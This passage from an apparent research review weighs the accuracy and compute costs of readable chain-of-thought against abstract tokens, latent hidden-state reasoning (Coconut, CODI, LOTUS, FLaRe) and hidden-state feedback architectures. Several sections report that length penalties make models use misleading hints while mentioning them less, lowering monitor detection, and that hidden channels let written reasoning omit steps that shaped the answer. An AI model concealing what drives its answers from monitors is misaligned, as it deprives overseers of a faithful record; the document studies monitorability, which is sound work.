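Abstract tokens cut the length by a factor of 8.8, and short readable responses cut it by a factor of 3.9. The readable responses therefore achieved 84% of the savings (1,128 of 1,349 tokens), but they used 2.3 times as many tokens as the abstract version and scored 2.2 points lower. Those two differences are the estimated penalty for keeping the text readable. For the other three models, readable responses used about 2.2 times as many tokens and scored 0.8 to 1.2 points lower.

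*Chain of Draft* leads to a similar estimate. Its drafts shortened reasoning on GSM8K by a factor of about 4.7, which would reduce the fully trained model's 1,671 tokens on MATH-500 to about 355, or 2.5 times as many as the abstract version used. This assumes that drafts work as well on harder problems, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

Both estimates may be too high, because neither readable version was rewarded for brevity during training. But the gap may be wider on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning in abstract tokens scored 44.4% with a third as many tokens as the short responses, which scored 39.4%.

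It is also unclear how much the invented vocabulary contributes to the remaining saving. Ramji and colleagues tried an older method that removes the written steps a few at a time during training and puts nothing in their place. On MATH-500, it scored 88.6% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 90.6% with the 32-billion one, slightly above the 88.0% and 90.2% for abstract tokens before reinforcement learning. With the two smaller models, abstract tokens scored about 2 points higher. The larger models may therefore have been able to do much of this reasoning internally, with or without special tokens. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning on the models trained with the older method, so the two methods can't be compared on their final scores.

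### Length penalties and monitoring

Developers can train a model to be brief by giving it less reward for longer answers. *ExpThink* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce the average number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The model mostly cut hesitation and backtracking, and "Wait" became 86% less common. But shortening the reasoning too much can reduce accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy on mathematics and programming was highest at an intermediate length.

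Removing repetition can make a trace easier to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* cites evidence that verbosity makes oversight harder for weaker models and puts more strain on human readers. But a short, clear trace may leave out what determined the answer.

*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (Little, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints added. Models trained with length penalties kept most of their accuracy and followed the hints about as often as before, but mentioned them less. At the strongest penalty, the share of cases in which a monitor caught the model using a hint fell from 69% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 60% to 48% for Qwen3-4B. To check whether shorter length alone explained the drop, Little deleted random sentences from the original models' reasoning until it was as short as that of the penalized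 models. The penalized models still revealed the hint 7 to 35 percentage points less often, so training had removed mentions of hints disproportionately.

Other results differ on how serious the side effects are. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that compression often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages, depending on the method. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports more laziness and shortcuts in Qwen3-4B, but no critically bad effects.

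The tax estimates above would be larger if developers also required the text to show what influenced the answer, because they might then have to give up some of the readable saving. Further training may avoid much of that increase. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, it restored most or all of what a monitor could learn from the text.

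## Reasoning steps replaced by hidden states

A model can also reason without choosing tokens, by passing its hidden states directly to the next step. Researchers have fine-tuned ordinary language models to do this, mostly on school mathematics, and compared them with models trained to write out the same steps. Hidden steps are faster, and in the smallest models they are about as accurate as written ones. At a billion parameters, most hidden-step methods are less accurate than written steps, and the gap is wider at 3 billion.

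### How Coconut removes the written steps

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. Coconut places a marker after the question to start this mode and runs the model for a fixed number of hidden steps. A second marker ends the mode, and the model then writes its answer.

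The model learns to use such inputs in stages. Suppose a man fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. The written solution for the daily total is 5 + 6 = 11, then 11 × 5 = 55. At first the model learns to write both steps. In the next stage, two hidden states replace the first step and the model writes only the second. Later, four hidden states replace both. Training scores only the remaining text, so the hidden states have to help the model predict that text but don't have to resemble the steps they replace.

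Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and trained several variants to find out which parts of the method matter. They designed ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles.

| What GPT-2 learned from | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| The same stages, with filler tokens in place of hidden states | 24.1% | 96.6% |
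| The same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Hidden states without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, Coconut achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that written steps gave over answering directly, using six hidden states where the written solutions took about 25 tokens. It scored 10 points higher feeding back hidden states than using filler tokens. Without the training stages, the model did slightly worse than one trained only on answers, so Coconut still needs written solutions during training.

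### CODI and SIM-CoT

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that models forget earlier lessons as Coconut's stages go by, so they trained in a single stage. The same model acts as teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write out the solution. As the student, it produces six hidden states and then the answer. Training minimises

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The first two terms measure errors in the teacher's text and the student's answer. L_KD measures how much the student's hidden states differ from the teacher's at the token just before the answer, which is the colon in "The answer is:". By then the written steps have shifted the teacher's internal state, and the student learns to reach a similar state without writing the steps. HyLaT's agents learned their six hidden states in much the same way.

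Most of the improvement came from the L_KD term, without which GPT-2's score on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also removed the last step from the teacher's solution, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that step, and its hidden state would then reflect little of the reasoning. Leaving the step in lowered the score to 31.7%.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7%, almost matching the 44.1% the model scored when it wrote out its reasoning steps. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps, but took 0.27 seconds per problem instead of 0.73.

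CODI compares teacher and student at only one position, so it gives no direct guidance about what each hidden state should contain. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds that guidance with a decoder, a second network that reconstructs each written step from the matching hidden state. The decoder is used only during training, so it adds no computation afterwards. Coconut's training collapsed with 8 or 16 hidden states, but with the decoder it stayed stable and accuracy kept rising. On GPT-2, the decoder raised Coconut's score by 8.2 points, putting it 2.1 points above written reasoning.

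### Can one vector hold several branches of a search?

The main theoretical argument for hidden steps is that a vector can represent several possibilities at once. In a ProsQA puzzle, the model reads statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and has to decide which of two categories someone called Alex belongs to. If Alex belongs to four categories at the start, a model reasoning in writing has to follow one of them and may reach a dead end. A hidden state could be a weighted sum of the vectors for all four. At the next step, the model could replace each category with the ones it leads to, exploring every branch at once.

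This is a case of graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, cite a proof that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the size of the network if the steps are hidden, and to the square of the size if they are written. Ignoring constant factors, a network of 100 points would need 100 hidden steps or 10,000 written ones. They also cite a result that looped transformers with spare positions to work in need a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If each pass doubles the length of the paths the model can detect, about seven passes are enough for 100 points.

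These proofs show only that some setting of a model's weights could search this way, not that training finds it. Hao and colleagues looked for evidence by making Coconut switch to text after one or two hidden steps and measuring the probability it gave each category. In one puzzle, after one step, the most probable of Alex's categories was "lempus", at only 0.33. After two steps, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different one of Alex's categories. The model seemed to have kept several options open before it settled on a good one.

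Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA by 19.5 points, but the experiment's control models suggest that the staged training produced nearly all of that gain. A model trained in the same stages with filler tokens in place of the removed reasoning steps scored within half a point of Coconut, and one with nothing in their place scored within 1.5 points.

Later tests had similar results. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the hidden steps from a trained Coconut model, and its score on these puzzles fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. The same search-like pattern also appeared in a model with filler tokens, which never feeds a hidden state back, while a Coconut model that does feed them back but was trained on a shuffled mix of stages showed the opposite pattern. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily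 Interpretable?*, found that Coconut and CODI could usually reach their final answers to logic puzzles without any hidden steps, whereas a model that wrote out its reasoning needed 92% of its steps on ProsQA.

The trained model does just as well with no intermediate steps of any kind, so the 19.5 points are not performance lost by making the reasoning readable. The puzzles take only three to six deductions, which may be few enough for GPT-2 to handle in one pass. A harder set could still show a benefit from searching in parallel.

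### Accuracy as models grow

Fan and colleagues collected GSM8K results at three model sizes for several methods, including their own, LOTUS. The models were trained on 385,000 problems whose solutions contain only expressions such as 10 × 3 = 30. PCCoT and KaVa each refine 24 hidden states in parallel over three passes. PCCoT is trained in the same way as CODI, and KaVa's training also uses the compressed KV cache of a model that writes out its steps.

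| Method | GPT-2 (0.1B) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| Answers only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| Coconut | 36.6% | 33.2% | not tested |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 44.8% | 42.2% | not tested |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| PCCoT | 49.5% | 54.2% | 54.7% |
| KaVa | not tested | 56.5% | 65.7% |
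| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| LOTUS with CODI | 43.1% | 58.3% | 70.6% |

Apart from LOTUS, every method with results at more than one model size falls further behind written reasoning as the model grows. CODI with SIM-CoT trails by 0.1 points on GPT-2, 2.3 at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 at 3 billion. Written steps improve on answering directly, and CODI with SIM-CoT achieves nearly all of that improvement on GPT-2, 92% of it at 1 billion and 72% at 3 billion.

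In these comparisons, readable steps give about the same accuracy as hidden ones for the smallest model and higher accuracy for the larger models. Hidden steps take less time, however, so the scores don't compare the two methods at equal compute.

Fan and colleagues report one possible explanation for the widening. SIM-CoT found that Coconut's hidden states became nearly identical in larger models and so stopped carrying distinct information. Hidden states may also make poor inputs for some models. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) trained Llama models of three sizes with Coconut and averaged their scores on four mathematics tests. Coconut scored 25.2% against 29.9% for written reasoning at 1 billion parameters, 50.3% against 50.5% at 3 billion, and 41.5% against 61.7% at 8 billion.

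The collapse at 8 billion parameters may be due more to the model's design than its size. The two smaller models use the same table to convert tokens into vectors and final hidden states into tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model has a separate table for each, so its final hidden states probably look less like its normal inputs. Liu and colleagues' method mixes each hidden state with an average of the embeddings of likely next tokens, which brings it closer to a normal input. Without this mixing, average accuracy fell by 8.0 points at 3 billion parameters and by 23.5 at 8 billion.

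### LOTUS

Coconut and CODI produce hidden states one after another, as a model does with written tokens. LOTUS, which Fan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, works on them all at once. On the Llama models, it places six blocks of 25 positions between the question and the answer, one block for each expected step of the solution. It then runs the whole set of 150 positions through the model six times:

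h_t = f(E + h_(t−1))

Here E is a set of learned starting vectors, h_t is the set of hidden states after pass t, and f is the language model, which can also attend to the question through its KV cache. LOTUS is therefore a looped transformer.

After the last pass in training, LOTUS converts each hidden state into a prediction of one token. The training target for each block of hidden states is the text of the corresponding step in the written solution, token by token. A separate term in the training objective rewards the right answer. In use, LOTUS produces the answer directly from the hidden states, without writing any steps.

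At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, 1.5 points below written reasoning. Adding CODI's extra training term raised its score to 70.6%, less than a point below. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning, though it was a point behind on the hardest set. Its shortfall on GSM8K doesn't widen much with model size.

At 1 billion parameters, the gap between LOTUS and written reasoning depends on the baseline. LOTUS is 1 point behind Fan and colleagues' written-reasoning model, which scored 58.4%. It would be more than 4 points behind the 61.6% that Shen and colleagues got from written reasoning with the same Llama model and similar training data.

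LOTUS cut reasoning time from 339 milliseconds for written reasoning to 133, a factor of 2.5. The total time, including the question and answer, fell by a factor of 2.1. When the models trained on solutions in full sentences, reasoning took 964 milliseconds in writing and 141 with LOTUS, a factor of 6.9. Accuracy in that case was 68.4% with written reasoning and 68.1% with LOTUS.

Part of that 6.9-fold speedup doesn't require hidden states. Writing arithmetic expressions instead of sentences cuts the time from 964 to 339 milliseconds, a factor of 2.8, and the model that writes expressions is also 3 points more accurate. Anyone who knows arithmetic can read the expressions. Only the remaining factor of about 2.5 requires hidden states.

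At nearly equal scores, the compute ratio favours LOTUS's hidden states when measured by elapsed time, but favours text when measured by arithmetic operations. LOTUS makes six passes over 150 positions, or 900 position-steps, whereas Shen and colleagues' written solutions averaged about 25 tokens as expressions and 69 as sentences. LOTUS therefore does roughly 36 times as much arithmetic as the expressions require while it reasons, and 13 times as much as the sentences require. It is still faster because a chip handling one question at a time has spare capacity and can process many positions together in little more time than one. Increasing the number of positions from 6 to 300 added only 30 milliseconds. A server busy with many users' questions would have less spare capacity, so the speed advantage could shrink or disappear.

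### Hidden states that spell out the steps

LOTUS closes most of the gap by making its hidden states more like text. The 3-billion-parameter model with the same looped design scored 63.3% when rewarded only for the answer, and training the hidden states to predict the written steps raised that to 70.0%. SIM-CoT's decoder similarly helped Coconut and CODI. In each case, training towards readable content improved accuracy, whereas a legibility tax would have reduced it.

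The same training makes LOTUS a poor test of how well a model could reason if its hidden states didn't have to follow written language. Its hidden states are trained to reproduce existing written solutions, so the most likely result is matching written reasoning at higher speed. A model might do better with steps that have no written equivalent, but this training discourages them.

A developer could also recover much of the reasoning. The most likely token for each LOTUS hidden state matches the reference solution 70.9% of the time, and the reference token is among the top five 85.8% of the time. Some mismatches come from other valid solutions. In one problem, the readout included the numbers 24 and 18, which belong to a different correct solution that never appeared in training. Across such alternative solutions, 64% of the distinctive numbers were among the top five candidates somewhere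 in the readout.

Such a readout takes almost no compute to produce, so a developer might keep some oversight and most of the speed. It would be a less reliable record than a written trace, since nearly a third of its tokens differ from the reference and the model doesn't use the readout when it answers. The search-like pattern in Coconut was also easy to read but had little influence on the answer.

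### Whether arithmetic answers depend on the hidden steps

Hidden steps matter more in arithmetic than in the logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the reasoning early and checked when the answer stopped changing. On the problem about pails of water, the model answered 85 with zero or one hidden steps, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 with four or more. Across GSM8K, Coconut and CODI generally reached their final answers after half to two-thirds of their hidden steps, while a model that wrote out its reasoning needed nearly all of it.

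When Aswal and colleagues removed every hidden step, Coconut's score on GSM8K fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. Some of Coconut's drop must come from the unfamiliar format, because 7.7% is less than half of what GPT-2 scores when trained to answer directly. The Coconut model trained on a shuffled mix of stages instead improved from 30.8% to 39.1%. It may have gone back to writing its steps, which it had kept practicing during training, and its new score is close to the 41.9% of the model that always writes them.

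The hidden steps also tend to follow the usual way of solving a problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden state into its ten most likely tokens and searched these for the numbers of a known solution in the right order. Including numbers already in the question, they found a complete solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's. The best of five solutions taken from other problems matched only 7% of the time for Coconut and 2% for CODI. Matches were less common on longer problems, with Coconut's rate falling from 99% for two steps to 38% for five.

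Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied longer chains with a small model trained from scratch using CODI's method. Each problem starts from a number and repeatedly applies

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

so the model can't know any value without the one before it. With two or three steps, the intermediate values appeared in the hidden states, and for two steps the researchers showed that changing those states changed the answer. With four or more, only the last one or two values appeared.

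This often worked because division by 50 discards information. If x is 10, the product can leave only five different remainders, so most of the history no longer matters. When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, multiplying by any nonzero remainder kept every earlier value distinct. The model then had to track the whole chain, and its accuracy fell and its intermediate values became less visible. Six hidden states seem to work well only for problems that are short or let the model discard earlier values, which is a serious limit for a method meant to replace long reasoning.

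### Flow matching

Coconut and CODI always produce the same hidden states for a given question, so they can't try a problem several ways and compare the results. A newer approach adds randomness. FLaRe, from Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, begins by training one network to compress a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers and another to turn them back into text. A language model then learns to produce such vectors from the question alone. It starts from random noise ε and moves towards the code z for a solution along the path

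z_t = (1 − t) ε + t z

as t goes from 0 to 1. During training the model learns the direction of travel, z − ε. When it faces a new question it follows its own estimate of that direction in 20 small steps, then writes its answer. Different noise can lead to different solutions.

| Model, GSM8K | Written reasoning | Answers only | KaVa | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.7% | 27.3% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
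| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.5% | 35.0% | 56.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.4% | 39.2% | 65.7% | 65.2% |

FLaRe is less accurate than written reasoning at every size, and the gap grows from 3.4 points on the smaller Llama model to 7.2 on the larger one. Ouali and colleagues report that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at a quarter of the latency, but based on the scores in the table, it reaches about 95% with the 1-billion-parameter model and 90% with the larger one. FLaRe was also trained on extra solutions and new questions that the written-reasoning baseline apparently didn't have. At 3 billion parameters, its accuracy is well below the 70.0% that Fan and colleagues report for LOTUS.

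FLaRe's experiments weaken the bandwidth argument. Increasing the code from 8 vectors to 32 let the decoder restore written solutions more exactly (99.4% correct, up from 96.8%), but accuracy on the problems fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. A larger code contains more detail that the model has to get right from the question alone. Compressing full-sentence solutions also worked about 10 points worse than compressing bare expressions.

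FLaRe even did better when its hidden reasoning was turned into text. The fully trained 1-billion-parameter model was right 59.1% of the time when it answered from the vectors. When the decoder first turned the same vectors into a written solution, accuracy rose to 62.6%. Some of that improvement must come from the decoder's extra work, since it has 3 billion parameters and writes one token at a time, which lets it repair small errors.

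Ouali and colleagues also tested whether answers follow the hidden reasoning. They changed one number in a question, took the model's reasoning for the changed version and inserted it into the original. With written reasoning, the model gave the changed question's answer in 97% of cases. The figure was 37% for the final version of FLaRe, 32% for CODI and 7% for Coconut. Many of the inserted thoughts were already wrong, and on pairs where the model could solve both questions, FLaRe's figure rose to 76%. Coconut's low figure is consistent with its accuracy in the same study, which at 1 billion parameters was only 1.1 points higher than that of a model trained on answers alone.

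### The written reasoning that hidden steps have to beat

Most of these studies compare hidden steps with a fairly weak form of written reasoning. Liu and colleagues' hybrid method, which adds hidden steps to ordinary text wherever the model is unsure of the next token, averaged 70.3% at 8 billion parameters, compared with 61.7% for text alone. This 8.6-point gap may show that hidden steps compensate for poor training, rather than measure a legibility tax. The text-only model scored only 49.5% on GSM8K, while Fan and colleagues' written model with 3 billion parameters scored 71.5% after training on a much larger set of solutions. The hybrid also does more computation wherever it adds hidden steps.

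Even the stronger baselines imitate short solutions to school problems. A written solution of 25 tokens is too short to include checking a result or starting again. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning do both, often over more than a thousand tokens per problem. Matching a few lines of arithmetic with six or even 150 hidden states is weak evidence about whether hidden states could replace these longer traces.

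Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to hidden steps. GRPO makes the tokens in successful answers more likely, but a hidden state has no probability to raise if the model doesn't sample it. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) cites two groups that found no significant gain from reinforcement learning on models with hidden reasoning. One applied GRPO to a model like Coconut. The other worked with a looped language model and attributed its result partly to software that handled the model's variable depth badly.

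Kshirsagar tested reasoning in hidden states on chess, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model first learned to explain its moves in words, then went through training stages like Coconut's. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61% but didn't make it choose the best move more often. A version trained with reinforcement learning to reason in words reached 52% legal moves. The test used about 100 positions, so the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

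The hidden steps probably didn't produce the improvement. Replacing them with random noise of the same size left the share of legal moves unchanged, both before and after reinforcement learning, and removing them did only mild harm. Kshirsagar concludes that training had changed the model's weights and that the model wasn't using its hidden steps as notes. This is one experiment by one researcher in one game, but it agrees with the results on logic puzzles, where the benefit also came from the training and remained when the hidden steps were removed.

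## Hidden states fed back alongside the text

A model can write its reasoning in words and also pass hidden states from one step to the next. Its trace looks ordinary, but the text no longer contains everything that reaches the next step. Coconut and LOTUS replace a written solution with a few hidden steps, whereas this approach keeps the written solution and adds hidden states. If the limited information that text can carry holds reasoning models back, passing hidden states as well should raise their scores.

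### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines the embedding of the sampled token, e_t, with the top-layer hidden state that produced the token, h_(t−1):

input_t = (W_H h_(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

Here W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The token controls how much of each coordinate of the transformed hidden state, W_H h_(t−1), gets through. If a coordinate is 2.0, a token with a gate of 0.9 lets through 1.8, and one with a gate of 0.1 lets through 0.2. Wang and colleagues chose this form because they feared that if the two vectors were simply added, the model might learn to ignore the hidden state. In a smaller test, addition worked about as well.

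Wang and colleagues also tested what information the feedback makes available to the first layer. They gave the model short lists of instructions in which an early line determined the answer, followed by up to 256 irrelevant lines and a colon. At the colon, they used a simple classifier to predict the answer from the vector entering the first layer. The classifier did little better than chance with an ordinary input, but was right at least 99.6% of the time when the input included the previous top-layer state. An ordinary model needs several layers to rebuild that information at each new token. They caution that the classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

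### Training in a few parallel passes

Transformers train quickly because they can process every position in a passage at once. The whole text is already available, and no position depends on the top-layer state of the one before it. Feeding hidden states back introduces that dependence, so computing the states exactly for a passage of 8,192 tokens would require running the model 8,192 times in a row.

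Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with a few passes over the whole passage. The first pass is ordinary and produces a top-layer state at every position. The second pass shifts those states one position to the right, combines them with the token embeddings and runs all positions again in parallel. A third pass does the same with the states from the second. Training minimises

L = L_1 + (L_2 + … + L_K) ÷ (K − 1)

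where L_k is the error in predicting the next token after pass k, and K is the number of passes. The L_1 term preserves the model's ability to work without feedback, so a user can switch the feedback off.

In training with K passes, a hidden state can influence only the next K − 1 positions, but a model in use feeds its state back for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, using one pass for 75% of batches and two for the rest. The model became unstable when they ran more passes than it had trained with. When they gave 3% of the batches a third pass, the prediction error stayed flat for 30 feedback steps, and a test with 1,000 steps was also stable.

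A few batches with a third pass may make a difference because they train the model on the kind of state it receives in use. Almost all of those states come from steps that already had feedback. Two-pass training feeds back only states from an ordinary first pass, so training doesn't include states produced with feedback until the third pass. Wang and colleagues say they don't know exactly why three passes are enough. The same mix did not stay stable when they trained on 400 billion tokens. Using three passes for the whole last quarter of training fixed the problem, as did raising the last stage from three passes to four.

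### Scores with feedback on and off

The table shows results after instruction tuning. Each arrow shows the effect of turning feedback on without changing the weights. Two of the feedback models were trained on 400 billion tokens, one with the 75-22-3 mix and the other with three passes throughout the last quarter of training. MBPP is a programming test like HumanEval, and the scores on both are the percentage of problems that the model solves in at least one of three attempts.

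| Test | Feedback model, 200B tokens | 400B tokens, 75-22-3 mix | 400B tokens, three passes in last quarter | Ordinary model, 200B / 400B / 1,000B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.5% → 67.9% | 67.9% → 71.0% | 68.1% → 70.7% | 62.9% / 68.4% / 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 43.8% → 45.6% | 46.0% → 45.4% | 45.4% → 49.0% | 42.4% / 46.4% / 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 42.5% → 45.1% | 46.5% → 47.2% | 45.7% → 46.4% | 37.2% / 44.9% / 50.0% |
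| MBPP | 38.4% → 39.8% | 40.5% → 40.6% | 40.2% → 41.4% | 38.6% / 40.3% / 41.9% |

Feedback raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.3, 0.8 and 2.0 points for the three models. It slowed generation by only about 2%, so the comparisons are close to equal in compute. With feedback off, the models do about as well as ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from damage to their text-only performance. The model with the smallest gains had unstable feedback, which may have held it back. With only one training run of each kind, a one-point difference on any single test could be chance.

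Feeding hidden states back might also let the model write less. In one example, the model without feedback used more than 300 tokens to work through the long division of 137 by 500, while the model with feedback gave 0.274 directly. The average effect was much smaller. Before instruction tuning, feedback shortened responses by about 3% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH-500, and lengthened them by 5% on HumanEval. The reduction was larger when the model had no example solutions to follow, and it faded after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues think this is because the example solutions come from ordinary models, so imitating them teaches the feedback model to go back to writing everything out.

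### What the extra passes cost

Wang and colleagues conclude that their models match or approach ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes take back part of that advantage. The 75-22-3 mix uses

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

passes per batch, which leaves a net factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.28, or about 1.17. The more stable schedule, with three passes in the last quarter, uses 1.5 passes per batch and leaves nothing.

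The three feedback models used as much training compute as ordinary training on 256, 512 and 600 billion tokens, so no baseline matches them in compute. Interpolating between the baselines gives a rough comparison, assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the token count. At equal training compute, the 200-billion-token feedback model is ahead by an average of 2.6 points on the four tests, though much of that lead is due to a low baseline score on HumanEval. The two 400-billion-token models are ahead by 0.4 and 0.8 points. This estimate slightly favours feedback because it doesn't count the three passes per batch that the feedback models also had during instruction tuning.

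*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and feedback models at equal training compute. Both kinds trained on the same unique text, and the ordinary models used their spare compute to go over it more times. Each kind was tuned separately at four sizes, from 60 million to 778 million parameters. Feedback did better when there was more unique text per parameter. With a budget equal to two ordinary passes through the data, feedback needed 8% more compute to reach the same prediction error at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, but saved 15% to 18% at 100 tokens and 44% to 48% at 400. An ordinary model learns less each time it rereads the text, so it can need a lot more compute to match even a small lead in prediction error.

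Those savings are for a model of fixed size. By the formula Huang and colleagues fitted to their results, an ordinary transformer about 1.2 times larger would reach a slightly lower error with the same text and training compute. A developer who cares only about training cost would therefore do better to build the larger ordinary model. But the larger model costs more for every token it generates, so feedback could still be cheaper for a developer with many users.

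Model size made little difference to the savings. In the formula, feedback has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by about 1.14, and this factor rises very slowly with model size. The rise was not statistically significant across the three smaller sizes, although including it improved the predictions for the largest. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 100 unique tokens per parameter, the formula gives a compute ratio of 1.83 if the factor keeps rising and 1.41 if it doesn't. Both figures are extrapolations, because such a model would be more than 100 times larger than any in the experiment.

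Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar results with another design in *Attention Latent Feedback*. They let each layer draw on the outputs of all deeper layers at the previous token, because they had found that the top layer was not the best single source. In three models with up to 4 billion parameters, feedback lowered the prediction error by nearly the same amount, so the benefit did not clearly grow with size. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, feedback helped as much as training on 1.38 times as many tokens. However, training used two passes in its last quarter, or about 1.25 on average, and accounting for this extra computation reduces the factor to about 1.1.

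### Feedback in a model that reasons at length

All these models are small, and most of the tests need only short answers. *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) instead adds feedback to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an existing model with 4.2 billion parameters, and trains it on long reasoning traces.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for the current token, called the residual stream. Cai and colleagues gave every token a second stream. All the layers read it and write to it, and its final state becomes its starting state at the next token. Each layer's read strength starts at zero, so the altered model initially produces the same outputs as the original and gradually learns to use the second stream. The design adds 2,752 parameters.

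Cai and colleagues compared it with an ordinary copy trained on the same 5 billion tokens. Feedback raised accuracy by 7.3 points on AIME 2024, 12.6 on AIME 2025 and 4.8 on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. It also shortened solutions by 9% to 16%. The gain on five broader tests was 1.5 points.

The feedback model was trained with six passes, so each token of fine-tuning took about 2.9 times as much compute as it did for an ordinary model. On the competition problems, a version fine-tuned on 0.5 billion tokens still scored 3.6 points higher than an ordinary model fine-tuned on 2 billion, and it used less compute. With equal compute, the two kinds of model were level on the broader tests. Reinforcement learning narrowed the feedback model's lead on the competition problems from 7.5 points to 4.2.

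This is good evidence of a positive legibility tax at this size, because the ordinary model could write thousands of tokens per problem and had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The gain also seems to come from the link between tokens, since a second stream that restarted at every token gained nothing in a smaller test. The size of the gap at equal compute is less certain, because the feedback model generated tokens at 66% to 86% of the ordinary model's speed. Even with its shorter solutions, its time per problem ranged from about the same as the ordinary model's to nearly 40% longer, and an ordinary model could use extra time to reason further or try again.

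Cai and colleagues then tested whether the second stream can hold reasoning that never appears in the text. They trained the model with filler tokens in place of part of its reasoning. With no visible reasoning, it solved 21% of GSM8K problems when it answered at once and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. An ordinary model trained the same way gained nothing from the filler, and the feedback model lost its gain when the researchers set the carried state to zero. So fluent written reasoning from such a model may leave out steps that affected the answer. The hidden channel was a useful supplement to text but a poor replacement for it, since the ordinary model scores more than 90% when it writes its reasoning out.

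### More computation through the same text channel

Other architectures let a model do more computation before choosing each token, without feeding the top-layer state from one token into the next. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent-depth model, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly to each token. A user can raise the number of repetitions after training, and they report that this dramatically improves performance on reasoning tasks. They describe the work as a proof of concept, in which they trained a single model at scale.

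Ouro, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is a family of looped transformers with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives the quantity that the first stage of training minimises:

L = Σ p(t) L_t − β H(p)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model stops after pass t, L_t is its prediction error at that point, and H(p) is larger when the stopping probabilities are more evenly spread. The last term, weighted by β, encourages the model to try different numbers of passes. A second training stage adjusts only the stopping rule, based on how much another pass would help.

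Ouro's developers report that their 2.6-billion-parameter model matches ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. But they ran it with four passes per token, which takes about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10.4 billion parameters, so most of the saving is in memory.

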